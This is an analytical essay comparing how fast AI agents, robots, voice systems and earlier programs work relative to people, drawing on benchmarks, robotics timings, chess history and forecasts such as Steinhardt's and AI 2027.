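METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has found a similar advantage in software work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on tasks they complete. The agents often write a program in one go instead of building it gradually, and they need to look up less. METR doesn't publish exact running times, because these vary with the company serving the model and the agent's set-up.

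METR is better known for its time horizons, which measure how difficult a task an agent can complete rather than how fast it works. If an agent has a time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed on half of the tasks that take a human expert two hours. The agent may finish in a small fraction of that time.

On longer desktop jobs, agents are quick but often leave the work incomplete. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a newer test in which about 70% of the tasks take a skilled person more than an hour. The best system in the original study fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. In the later tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra at high effort took about 15 minutes per task and scored 75%, but that includes partial credit. A person who had to finish the remaining work might lose much of the time saved.

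People still have an advantage when the screen changes quickly. In the games in *Realtime-Bench* (2026), people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while AI agents took 2.9 to 11.1 seconds per action. However, GPT-6 Astra did far better than people on the web tasks.

### Checking, failures and uncertain human times

An agent's running time doesn't include the time someone spends checking its work. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, compares two figures for GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks. OpenAI announced that leading models could do the tasks about 100 times faster than experts, a figure that counts only the models' time. In OpenAI's full study, GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster once the time an expert spends reviewing every result and redoing the failures was included.

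If a task takes $H$ minutes without AI, and a person spends $P$ minutes giving instructions, $L$ waiting and $V$ checking, then

$$\text{speed-up} \le \frac{H}{P + L + V}$$

For GPT-5, human review alone limits the speedup to 3.6 times, because even an infinitely fast model would leave about 28% of the original working time. This seriously limits how much AI can speed up office work today. The limit comes from how quickly people can check results and how often models make mistakes, so more reliable models would remove it but better chips wouldn't.

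Lijo also estimates how reliable a model would have to be for checking its work to stop being worthwhile. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and a missed error takes up 600, that point comes when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that a model meets this standard, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

Leaving out failed attempts makes agents look faster than they are. In *BIABench* (2026), a test in which agents analyse microscope images, the worst runs took a median of 21 minutes and the good ones 10. If we treat these medians as averages and suppose that an agent succeeds half the time, each success would follow one failure on average, so a good result would take about 31 minutes. This also assumes that someone notices the failures immediately.

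Human times are uncertain too. METR asks people to work as fast as they can and averages only their successful attempts. These people are skilled but new to each task, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would take. Long tasks are even harder to time, and METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its set that take eight hours or more. Estimates are a weak substitute for measured times. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), professionals estimated that a sample of tasks would take 1.70 hours on average, but colleagues who did them took 1.37 hours.

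People may also work below full speed, especially if they are paid by the hour. In a discussion of the forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, its writer considers whether well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's participants on the longest tasks. If people in the other studies could also work twice as fast, the agents' 8.5-fold lead in office work would shrink to just over fourfold, and Astra would be slower than people on OSWorld. So the evidence that agents are faster is much stronger for work they can do through programs than for short jobs on the desktop.

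An agent's running time also depends partly on its instructions. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents how long to work on each of 222 tasks. When told to work 16 times as long on the same task, GPT-6 Astra ran about 12 times as long and Claude Fable 5.1 about twice as long. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then sat idle, so a long run doesn't prove that the agent needed the time.

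### Ten thousand agents on one problem

A company can also run many agents at once. OpenAI did this in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents proved that the equations can, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and verify it.

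The agents generated about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million each. If all of them ran the whole time, each produced about 41 tokens a second, which is an ordinary speed. A single agent would need about 100 years to generate all 130 billion tokens at that rate, or five and a half years at 750 tokens a second, the speed of the Cerebras service for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These figures probably exaggerate how long one agent would take to find the proof, because many of the 10,000 must have followed ideas that led nowhere. Parallel work is most useful for this kind of search. If each independent attempt has a probability $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

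$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts work well in mathematics because a computer can recognise a correct proof. They help much less when an agent fails for the same reason every time. On OSWorld, giving GPT-6 Astra five attempts at each task raised its completion rate only from 87.2% to 88.0%.

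Parallel work also can't shorten a series of steps in which each depends on the last. If a project takes $W$ hours of work in total and its longest chain of dependent steps takes $D$ hours, then $n$ equally fast agents need at least

$$T \ge \max\left(D,\; \frac{W}{n}\right)$$

More agents reduce $W/n$, but only faster agents or a shorter method reduce $D$. The Navier–Stokes work had at least one stage that depended on an earlier result. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on a related problem, the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. OpenAI then gave their solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, moved more agents to that problem and passed useful ideas between groups. If both efforts started together, the agents had about 38 hours to build on the Euler result. Faster inference could have shortened both stages.

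This much parallel work is expensive. The programmer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The share for Navier–Stokes would be $6.5 million. This is consistent with Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), which reports that OpenAI executives mentioned "millions of dollars".

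Comparing the agents' 88 hours with the roughly 90 years mathematicians had worked on the problem isn't a fair timed test, because the agents could draw on earlier mathematics. There is also a dispute over how much they owed to recent work. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of adopting a method that he and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had been using. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. Nobody knows how long people would have needed from the same starting point.

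Running ten thousand agents in parallel would do little to speed up the average OSWorld task, because an agent has to see the result of each round before planning the next. GTA1 already generates several plans at once and then chooses between them. On the user-account task, this extra planning and judging was the main reason GTA1 took almost twice as long as Agent S2.

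## Robots, speech and other tasks in real time

An agent can take its time deciding where to click in a settings menu, but when it must respond to a ball in flight or a person in conversation, a correct response that comes too late is a wrong one. Machines vary widely in speed at such real-time tasks. The language-model agents in Realtime-Bench were several times slower than people at fast screen games, and some machines need minutes to load a few dishes. Others already react about five times as fast as people, so the slowness of current agents does not by itself show that people have a lasting advantage in real-time work.

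### How quickly people respond

In *Factors Influencing the Latency of Simple Reaction Time*, Woods and colleagues (2015) asked 1,469 people to press a button when a shape appeared on a screen. The average response took 231 milliseconds, or 213 after the researchers subtracted equipment delay. A language model running at 50 tokens a second produces about 12 tokens in 231 milliseconds, which allows almost no reasoning. At 750 tokens a second, it produces about 170.

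People reply in conversation about as quickly as they press a button. *Universals and Cultural Variation in Turn-Taking in Conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) compared answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages and found an average gap between speakers of about 208 milliseconds, ranging from 7 in Japanese to 469 in Danish. But people need at least 600 milliseconds to prepare a single word, according to *Timing in Turn-Taking and Its Implications for Processing Models of Language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015). Listeners must therefore predict how a sentence will end and start planning their reply before it does. Athletes also use prediction when they start moving before an opponent hits the ball. A machine could match people by predicting as well as they do, or by reacting so fast that it needs less prediction.

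### The delay inside a robot

Many recent general-purpose robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A response goes through five steps:

1. The camera takes a picture. At 30 pictures a second, up to 33 milliseconds can pass before an event appears in one.
2. An image encoder converts the picture into numbers.
3. The main network combines these numbers with the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints.
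4. The model generates the next movements.
5. Motor controllers turn the movements into electric currents, and the arm starts to accelerate.

The start-up Physical Intelligence timed the middle three steps for π0, its 2024 model with 3.3 billion weights. On an RTX 4090, a graphics card made for gaming, encoding the images from three cameras took 14 milliseconds, running the main network took 32, and generating the movements took 27. That adds up to 73 milliseconds, about a third of a human reaction time. Sending the data to a separate computer over Wi-Fi added another 13 milliseconds.

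The robot's actual reaction can be much slower, because the model doesn't run continuously. π0 generates 50 movements at a time. In the original experiments, the faster robots carried out 25 of them, at 50 a second, before the model processed a new picture. An event just after one picture could therefore not reach the model for half a second, and the robot would respond nearly 0.6 seconds after the event. The motors receive a new command every 20 milliseconds, which makes movements smooth, but the reaction still takes more than twice as long as a human's.

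### How designers cope with a slow model

Generating several actions at once, as π0 does, is called action chunking. OpenVLA, a model with about 7 billion weights, originally generated each movement one token at a time and managed about four movements a second. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) changed it to produce eight whole movements in a single pass. It then generated about 110 movements a second on an A100, and each pass took 73 milliseconds.

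Another solution is to use a slow planner to guide a fast controller. The robot company Figure did this with Helix in 2025. A model with 7 billion weights interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second and sends the controller a compressed description of what to do. The controller, a network with 80 million weights, combines the latest description with new camera images and adjusts the joints 200 times a second. If an object slips, the controller can tighten the grip without waiting for a new plan.

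Dividing the work between a planner and a controller saves a lot of memory traffic. At 2 bytes per weight, running the planner eight times a second means reading about 112 gigabytes a second, and running the controller 200 times a second means reading 32 gigabytes. Running the whole planner 200 times a second would require 2,800 gigabytes a second. An H100 has enough bandwidth for that, but a walking robot would have to carry the chip and its power supply.

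Robots can also compute their next movements while they carry out the current ones. If the model takes 100 milliseconds and each movement lasts 20, the robot completes five more movements before the new plan is ready. Switching abruptly to the new plan can make the arm jerk, for example if the old plan goes round a cup on the left and the new one on the right. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, keep those five movements fixed and have the model fill in the rest to join them smoothly. When they added 200 milliseconds of artificial delay, for a total of about 300, their robots kept working at the same speed. A common alternative, which averages overlapping plans, made the arms shake until a safety stop cut in. The new method keeps the robot moving, but the robot doesn't react to sudden changes any sooner.

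The developers of these and similar systems have published the following figures:

| System | Weights | Hardware | Time per model run | Commands a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, modified (2025) | 7 billion | Nvidia A100 | 73 ms for 8 movements | 110 |
| Nvidia GR00T N1 (2025) | 2.2 billion | Nvidia L40 | 64 ms for 16 movements | 120 |
| Gemini Robotics (2025) | Not published | Data centre and robot | About 250 ms from camera to movement | 50 |
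| Helix (2025) | 7 billion and 80 million | On the robot | 110–140 ms for the planner, 5 ms for the controller | 200 |
| π0, faster software (2025) | 3 billion | RTX 4090 | About 33 ms | Up to 480 |
| Helix 02 (2026) | Adds a 10-million-weight controller | On the robot | 1 ms for the new controller | 1,000 |

*Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the faster version of π0. The team removed unnecessary work from the software and ran the model on every frame from a camera recording 30 frames per second. Their robot then caught a falling pen in every trial. A pen falls about 20 centimetres in 200 milliseconds, so the robot has little time to react. It used the same type of graphics card as in the original timings, which suggests that much of the earlier delay came from software.

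### Language models at the controls

General-purpose language models are slower than these specialised models but can now control robots too. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, attributes the long delay between commands to slow thinking and slow internet connections, and says engineers can probably overcome both. Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that engineers have already trained. Helix divides the work in the same way.

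Direct control can still work, however. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a two-armed robot from camera images. The model succeeded in 90% of trials on the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30% for conventional software. The team had to adjust the system for the model's latency, and each trial cost about $5.

The largest recent comparison is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026). Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. It practised each of ten tasks five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. A model can do its slow thinking in advance by writing code, because the finished program runs without the model having to reason again before every movement.

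GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, but together the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The score measures success and partial progress rather than speed, and Artificial Analysis covers time and cost separately. The models were unable to do the laundry task, so those results can't show whether a model that could do it would be slow.

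On real robots, failures account for most of the time per finished task. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks on a benchmark called RoboDojo-RC. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of tokens. If an attempt takes $t$ minutes and succeeds with probability $p$, the average time per completed task is

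$$T = \frac{t}{p}$$

With $T = 30$ and $p = 0.1$, a single attempt takes about three minutes. Playground, which sells evaluations of such models, projects that success could reach nine in ten within a year if the pace since September holds. The time per completed task would then fall from 30 minutes to about three, even if attempts got no faster. That may still be slower than a person, and a trend of less than three months is weak support for a one-year forecast. But a faster chip alone would help less than a more reliable model, because doubling the speed of each attempt would still leave 15 minutes per success.

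### What Gemini Robotics 2.5 achieved in the factory

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a specialised model, on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents it as more dexterous, reliable and safe. Abel (2026), in *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5*, reports that DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, from serving food with tongs to using a laboratory pipette. Success rates were 30–100% higher than for earlier versions, and the robots completed operations 20–30% faster. The speed comparison also appears to be with earlier versions, so it doesn't show how close the robots came to human speed.

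DeepMind also tested the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot took metal parts from jumbled crates and arranged them in trays in the order each car needed. One model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 directed the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, which is a measure of reliability rather than speed. Abel notes that human workers make almost no mistakes at this job.

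Errors can also slow a production line. Suppose a robot handles a part in 10 seconds and someone needs a minute to correct each failure. With a failure rate of 4%, corrections add an average of 2.4 seconds per part, so the work takes almost a quarter longer.

### Talking without awkward gaps

Voice assistants used to run three systems in turn. One transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third read it aloud. OpenAI reported average delays of 2.8 seconds for its early voice mode with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. GPT-4o, which handles sound directly, cut the average to 320 milliseconds in 2024.

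Such a system may still have to decide that the user has finished before it replies. Full-duplex systems listen and talk at the same time, as people can. Moshi, a model with 7 billion weights from the French laboratory Kyutai, processes sound in steps of 80 milliseconds. In each step, it takes in the user's sound and generates its own, which may be silence. It takes one step to collect the sound and delays the fine detail of its own voice by another, so the theoretical latency is 160 milliseconds. Kyutai measured about 200 milliseconds on an Nvidia L4, a modest data-centre chip.

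At 2 bytes per weight, the model takes up about 14 gigabytes, which an L4 can read in about 47 milliseconds. That leaves the chip about 33 milliseconds of each 80-millisecond step for its other work. One token every 80 milliseconds would seem slow in a text service, but it is fast enough for a model to speak without pauses.

*Full-Duplex-Bench* (Lin et al., 2025) measured turn-taking and found that Moshi started its reply 265 milliseconds after the speaker finished, while Google's Gemini Live took 1.3 seconds. Nvidia reports 170 milliseconds for PersonaPlex, a 2026 model based on Moshi and of the same size. Moshi and PersonaPlex, both full-duplex models, reply about as quickly as people do.

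They were worse at detecting when to reply. Moshi also started talking almost every time the speaker paused before finishing. A system that waits for a full second of silence would interrupt less often but would always reply late. Systems could avoid this trade-off by better predicting when the speaker will finish, as people do.

Difficult questions cause a different delay, because a model may reason before it speaks. Reasoning for 1,000 tokens takes 20 seconds at 50 tokens a second, or 1.3 seconds at 750. Designers can let a small, fast model keep the conversation going while a large one works on the answer, much as people say "let me think" to fill a pause.

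### Contests that machines win

Machines do best when the task is narrow and a small network can control every movement. In *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) raced their drone, Swift, against three human champions. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, beating the best human time by about half a second. It used an on-board camera and computer and had trained mainly in simulation.

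Swift took about 40 milliseconds to respond to what its sensors detected, compared with about 220 for expert pilots. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour travels 5 metres in those extra 180 milliseconds. Swift also had a motion sensor, whereas the pilots watched a video feed and couldn't feel the drone accelerate. But the pilots coped better with the unexpected and could keep racing after a crash if the drone still flew. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi, using a single forward-facing camera.

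Table tennis is harder for a robot because it also has to move an arm and read the spin of the ball. Google DeepMind's robot won 13 of 29 matches in 2024. It beat every beginner and about half of the intermediate players but lost to all the advanced ones. The researchers blamed system delays for some of the robot's trouble with fast balls. It struggled with low balls partly because its software kept the bat away from the table to avoid a collision. In 2026 Sony described a stronger robot, Ace, which won three of five matches against elite players but lost both matches against professionals.

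Motors can be very fast when the object they handle is always in the same place. In 2025 students at Purdue University built a machine that solved a Rubik's cube in 0.103 seconds, about half the time a person would need to notice the cube.

AI can also get a robot working faster than people can. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone on tasks with a robot dog that Anthropic employees had attempted the previous August. It was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at the tasks people had completed. The teams had no robotics experts and had to connect to the robot and write software for it, so the result mainly concerns programming. Ilie and colleagues add that language models are far from solving robotics.

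### Slow hands

Household work combines most of the difficulties, because every home is different and objects slip, bend and block one another from view. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* notes that, by DeepMind's own figures, robots using the earlier Gemini Robotics 2 are still slow and clumsy at the most fiddly tasks.

Robots can be slow even when AI isn't controlling them. In October 2025 Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried Neo, a humanoid home robot from the company 1X, while a human operator controlled it through a virtual-reality headset. The robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a nearby fridge and five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. A person could have done either job much faster. Since the operator was making the decisions, the delay must have come from the robot's body, the controls or what the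 operator could see and feel.

Repetitive handling has improved more quickly. Robots from the Chinese company Robotera sorted about 100 parcels an hour when they started work at a logistics centre, according to *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026), published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. After half a year of adjustments, they sorted 1,200 an hour, about the pace of a skilled worker. 虎嗅网 points out that the company hasn't published how often the robots stopped or needed human help. Even so, a fixed limit of the chips or motors can't easily explain a twelvefold improvement in six months.

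### Which causes of slowness could last

Slow inference can make a robot move slowly even when its motors are fast. If a robot sees an obstacle at distance $d$, responds after a delay $\tau$ and can brake at a rate $a$, then its speed $v$ has to satisfy

$$v\,\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

Suppose a robot arm is 10 centimetres from an obstacle and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. To stop in time with a delay of half a second, it can move at no more than 0.19 metres a second. Cutting the delay to 50 milliseconds raises the limit to 0.78, about four times as fast, and with no delay at all it would be 1 metre a second. Better perception also allows faster movement, because a robot that detects obstacles sooner or judges their position more accurately can leave a smaller margin. Neither the delay nor the imperfect perception looks permanent, because small controllers already react faster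 than people and perception depends mostly on software and training.

It is less certain that robots will match people in grip and touch. Human hands are strong, soft and full of sensors, and robot makers have not matched them. But Physical Intelligence's robots inserted a key and spread peanut butter with cameras alone, after more training on demonstrations. The roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* had assumed that both tasks would require a sense of force. Dettmers doubts that robots will soon be useful for much physical work, mainly because data from the physical world are expensive to collect. That is a serious obstacle to progress, but it affects the cost of training a robot, not how fast the robot works once trained.

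Safety rules can keep a robot slower than its hardware allows. Industrial standards limit many robot arms to 250 millimetres a second when a worker guides them with hand-held controls. At that speed, an arm needs two seconds to reach an object half a metre away. The energy of a collision rises with the moving mass and with the square of the speed, so a light arm can move faster than a heavy one at the same risk. Society might choose to keep robots in homes slower than people for a long time, but that limit would come from rules about their use, not from the hardware.

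In robotics, the strongest argument for a hardware ceiling is energy. A data centre can easily supply the 700 watts that a single H100 uses, but in a humanoid robot with a battery of about 2 kilowatt-hours, the chip alone would drain the battery in less than three hours. A human brain runs on 20 watts. Robots can avoid the problem by sending hard questions to a data centre and keeping a small controller on board. The round trip through optical fibre to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away takes about 10 milliseconds, a small fraction of human reaction time. Robots without a connection have to rely on smaller models or more efficient chips, and Ho and colleagues estimate that a 200-fold gain in chip efficiency is possible.

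Delays that people and robots share, such as the time a kettle takes to boil, could keep robots from finishing a task sooner than people but would not make them permanently slower.

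## Past cases and past forecasts

Machines have often been able to do a task properly years before they could do it quickly. If they later became fast at most of those tasks, the slowness of today's household robots is weak evidence for a permanent ceiling. A task that machines still did slowly decades later would be stronger evidence. Forecasts of AI speed offer another test, because some are now old enough to compare with measured speeds.

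### Chess engines in 1997

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using a supercomputer that examined about 200 million positions a second. Programs on ordinary computers were much weaker. In the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil puts them at 2,400 to 2,500 on the Elo scale, the rating system for chess players. Kasparov's rating was about 2,800. If one player's rating is $d$ points below the other's, the weaker player's expected score per game is

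$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

For a gap of 350 points, this comes to 0.12, or about 12 points from 100 games.

More thinking time would have narrowed the gap. As a rule of thumb, doubling a program's time in that period added 50 to 70 points to its rating. At 60 points per doubling, closing the 350-point gap would have taken about six doublings, or nearly 60 times as long. Tournament players averaged about three minutes per move, so a home computer would have needed nearly three hours per move to play at Kasparov's level. At 40 points per doubling, it would have needed about 21 hours.

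In 2006, Deep Fritz, running on a desktop computer, beat the world chess champion, Vladimir Kramnik, under normal time limits. Three years later, a program on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires, scoring 9.5 out of 10. The phone examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, less than a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate, which means much of the progress came from better software.

### Whether AI is always faster once it works

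In the same discussion, a commenter claimed that whenever AI has been able to do a task, it has done it "far far faster than humans". Erdil objected that the size of AI's speed advantage varies widely between tasks. Erdil estimated that a computer multiplies whole numbers at least ten billion times as fast as a person, but a language model at 50 tokens a second writes only about 20 times as fast as a quick typist. The advantage is far smaller on the harder task, and it could shrink further on even harder ones.

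Gwern couldn't think of a machine that does something better than people but more slowly. Gwern noted that chess and Go programs beat people at every time limit, except perhaps in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. Robots are slow at many jobs, but they are usually worse than people at those jobs too.

Erdil replied by citing the home computers of 1997 and argued that the commenter's claim was true by definition, because people say that AI can do a task only after it beats the best humans at it. Nobody called the amateur-level Go programs of the past superhuman but very slow, although Erdil thinks that description would have been equally accurate.

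Gwern denied that the claim was a tautology and doubted the example. Old chess programs examined almost every move, while strong players followed a few promising lines much further. If a program effectively has to consider six replies at each turn, looking one turn further ahead takes six times as long, so 60 times as much time lets it look only slightly more than two turns further. Extra time therefore helped people more. Gwern added that home computers had perhaps 16 megabytes of memory, and that more time is useless once memory runs out.

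Another participant pointed out that Gwern gave both sides more time, while Erdil gave it only to the machine. Erdil's comparison is the right one for judging speed at equal quality. Memory was probably a smaller obstacle than Gwern suggests, because a chess program can keep searching when its table of stored positions is full, though less efficiently. So it seems that the home computers of 1997 could match a grandmaster, but only by taking much longer.

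Gwern is right, however, that the comparison is trivial if the machine has unlimited time. By that standard, superhuman chess existed as soon as someone described a way to search all possible games. A case is informative only if the machine is slower by a factor that someone might tolerate, such as 60.

Erdil also offered a version of the claim that isn't true by definition. Once a machine can match people by using far more computation, the extra computation it needs may fall steeply, so that it soon goes from much slower than people to much faster. Erdil saw some truth in this but didn't attribute it to high serial speed. This version predicts a short interval between the first slow success and the first fast one, which can be checked against other cases.

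### Olympiad mathematics

The interval was about a year at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Contestants solve three problems in each of two sessions, which last four and a half hours each. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems, one point short of a gold medal. They solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, 16 times the length of a whole session. People had also translated the problems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

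AlphaProof was slow because it generated many variations of a problem, tried to prove them and trained on the successful proofs until it could prove the original. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each used a language model that reasoned in ordinary text, so nobody had to translate the problems into Lean. Both models solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems within the contest's time limits, enough for a gold medal.

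Faster chips can't explain most of this improvement. The memory bandwidth of Google's chips has grown by about 35% a year, while the time for the slowest problems fell at least sixteenfold. The companies may have used more chips in parallel in 2025, but they didn't publish how many. Finishing within the same time limit as the contestants doesn't show that the models were faster than the best of them.

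### Simulated brains

The speed of a brain simulation is measured against the brain itself. In 2013, researchers in Japan and Germany simulated a network of 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on Japan's K computer, one of the fastest supercomputers of the time. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes, 2,400 times slower than real time.

Other work simulated a much smaller network of about 77,000 neurons, which represents the tissue under a square millimetre of cortex. In 2018, supercomputers took about three times as long as the real tissue would. By 2022, a single server with ordinary processors ran the network faster than real time. In 2023, a group in Aachen, Germany, ran it 20 times faster than real time on a cluster of programmable chips. The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, so at that speed the chips had to compute each step and exchange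 the results within 5 microseconds.

The 2013 simulation had about 22,000 times as many neurons as the small network, so the two results don't show that anyone sped up the same task 48,000-fold. Simulations with as many neurons as a whole human brain have still run dozens of times slower than real time.

That gap would matter for AI only if an AI system had to copy the brain neuron by neuron. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, compares this with reproducing an old game console. The Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. In 2011, a programmer struggled to reproduce it perfectly in real time on a 3-gigahertz computer, which was a thousand times faster. But programs that reproduced the games well enough to play had run on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s. An exact copy can therefore need over a hundred times as much computing as a good substitute.

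### Gaps that lasted for decades

Byrnes also gives the example of Pong, one of the first video games, which came out in 1972. In 2011, 39 years later, the fastest computer available still couldn't simulate every transistor of the original machine in real time, though playing Pong doesn't require simulating the machine that way.

Robots allow a closer comparison with people. In 1979, a wheeled robot at Stanford used a television camera to cross a room full of chairs without help. It took five hours to cover about 20 metres, hundreds of times as long as a person would take. Computing hardware limited its speed, because after each metre the robot stood still for 10 to 15 minutes while a computer worked out where the obstacles were. It took until 2005 for a driverless car to complete a 212-kilometre desert course, in just under seven hours, and until 2023 for the drone Swift to beat human champions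 in a race. These tasks differ, but in each the machine had to find its way quickly from what its sensors detected.

The speed gap between robots and people has narrowed a lot in laundry folding. In 2010, a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded 50 unfamiliar towels without a failure but took nearly 25 minutes per towel. By 2022, a Berkeley-led group had cut the time to under two minutes per garment, with a success rate of 93%. If a person needs ten seconds per item, the robots went from about 150 times slower than a person to about 12 times slower.

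Household work is the best historical case for a lasting speed gap, because researchers have combined cameras with robot arms since the 1960s and people are still faster at most chores. But for most of that time, robots couldn't do the chores reliably at any speed. The long delay is mainly evidence of how hard it is to make robots capable of chores, and much weaker evidence of how fast they can work once they are.

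### Selection bias

Any list of this kind over-represents speed gaps that closed. A case is easy to find if someone recorded a slow time and later a fast one, but people rarely publish times for a method that stays too slow to use. Companies also tend to release a product only when it is fast enough to sell.

One participant in the discussion with Erdil and Gwern tried to find a fair version of the question but thought each attempt had a trivial answer. Machines remain slower than people at plenty of tasks if impractically slow methods count as being able to do a task, or if the list includes abilities that machines gained last year. If engineers must have had twenty years to speed up the machine, there are no such tasks, but until recently faster chips alone would have guaranteed that result. Chips that double in speed every two years become about 1,000 times faster in twenty. A program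 that took 60 times as long as a grandmaster in 1997 would take a seventeenth of the grandmaster's time by 2017, with no change to its software.

This weakens the chess case as evidence about the future, since chips may improve more slowly from now on. The olympiad case is more relevant because most of the gain came from a different method. The desktop tasks in OSWorld also avoid some of the selection bias, because researchers chose them and published human times in 2024, when agents failed at most of them. By September 2026, the best agent was slightly faster than those times.

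### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

In 2023, Steinhardt forecast how fast the language models of 2030 would run. He first measured existing models by asking them to count up to various numbers and fitting a line to the times, which separates the initial wait from the time per token. In April 2023, GPT-4 produced about 8 tokens a second. This was almost exactly the rate of clipped inner speech, which he used as the human speed. GPT-4 had reached 12 tokens a second by the time he published, so the 40 that Hill-Smith and Cameron recall probably dates from later that year.

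His median forecast was that models would process five times as many words a minute as people, with an interquartile range of 0.5 to 20 times. The low end allowed for larger models. In a family of open models he tested, making a model $k$ times larger slowed it by a factor of about $k^{0.6}$, so a tenfold increase in size made it about four times slower. He chose five partly for an economic reason unrelated to hardware limits, which was that he expected little practical benefit from going much faster.

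Five times human speed is about 42 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis has measured GPT-6 Astra at 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 62. Leading models have already passed his median for 2030 and are well inside his range. The forecast isn't settled, since the best models of 2030 could be larger and slower.

Steinhardt also calculated that a company could run the same model at 125 times human speed, or about 1,050 tokens a second, by paying five times as much for each unit of computing. His rule is that cutting throughput by a factor of $k$ makes a model $k^2$ times faster, so with $k = 5$, a model that starts at five times human speed becomes 25 times faster.

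A service close to that speed appeared in June 2026. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) describes a sparse model with a trillion weights that generates between 1,000 and about 1,200 tokens a second on one machine with eight ordinary GPUs. The engineers stored the experts' weights in 4 bits and kept the rest of the model at its original precision. They also used a form of speculative decoding in which a small model guesses a whole block of tokens in one pass instead of one token at a time.

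The service was about ten times as fast as Xiaomi's standard one and cost three times as much. Steinhardt's rule implies that a tenfold speed-up should cost $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, times as much. The agreement is partly luck, because Xiaomi got its speed from better software and lower-precision numbers rather than by spreading the work over more chips, and the price was a promotion for a two-week trial. Other companies charge more than the rule implies. Fast mode in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* costs twice the standard price for up to 2.5 times the speed, while the rule implies 1.6 times the price. OpenAI's Ultrafast mode for GPT-6 Astra costs six times the standard price for up to eight times the speed, while the rule implies 2.8 times. Steinhardt was right that such speeds were possible, but his rule predicts prices poorly.

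### The speeds assumed in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, depends on AI systems that do research much faster than people. Its *Compute Forecast* assumes that the leading company's research agents will average 230 tokens a second in the first quarter of 2027 and 430 in the last quarter. It describes the average for the year as about 20 times human thinking speed. Compared with the rate of clipped inner speech, the agents would be 27 to 51 times as fast.

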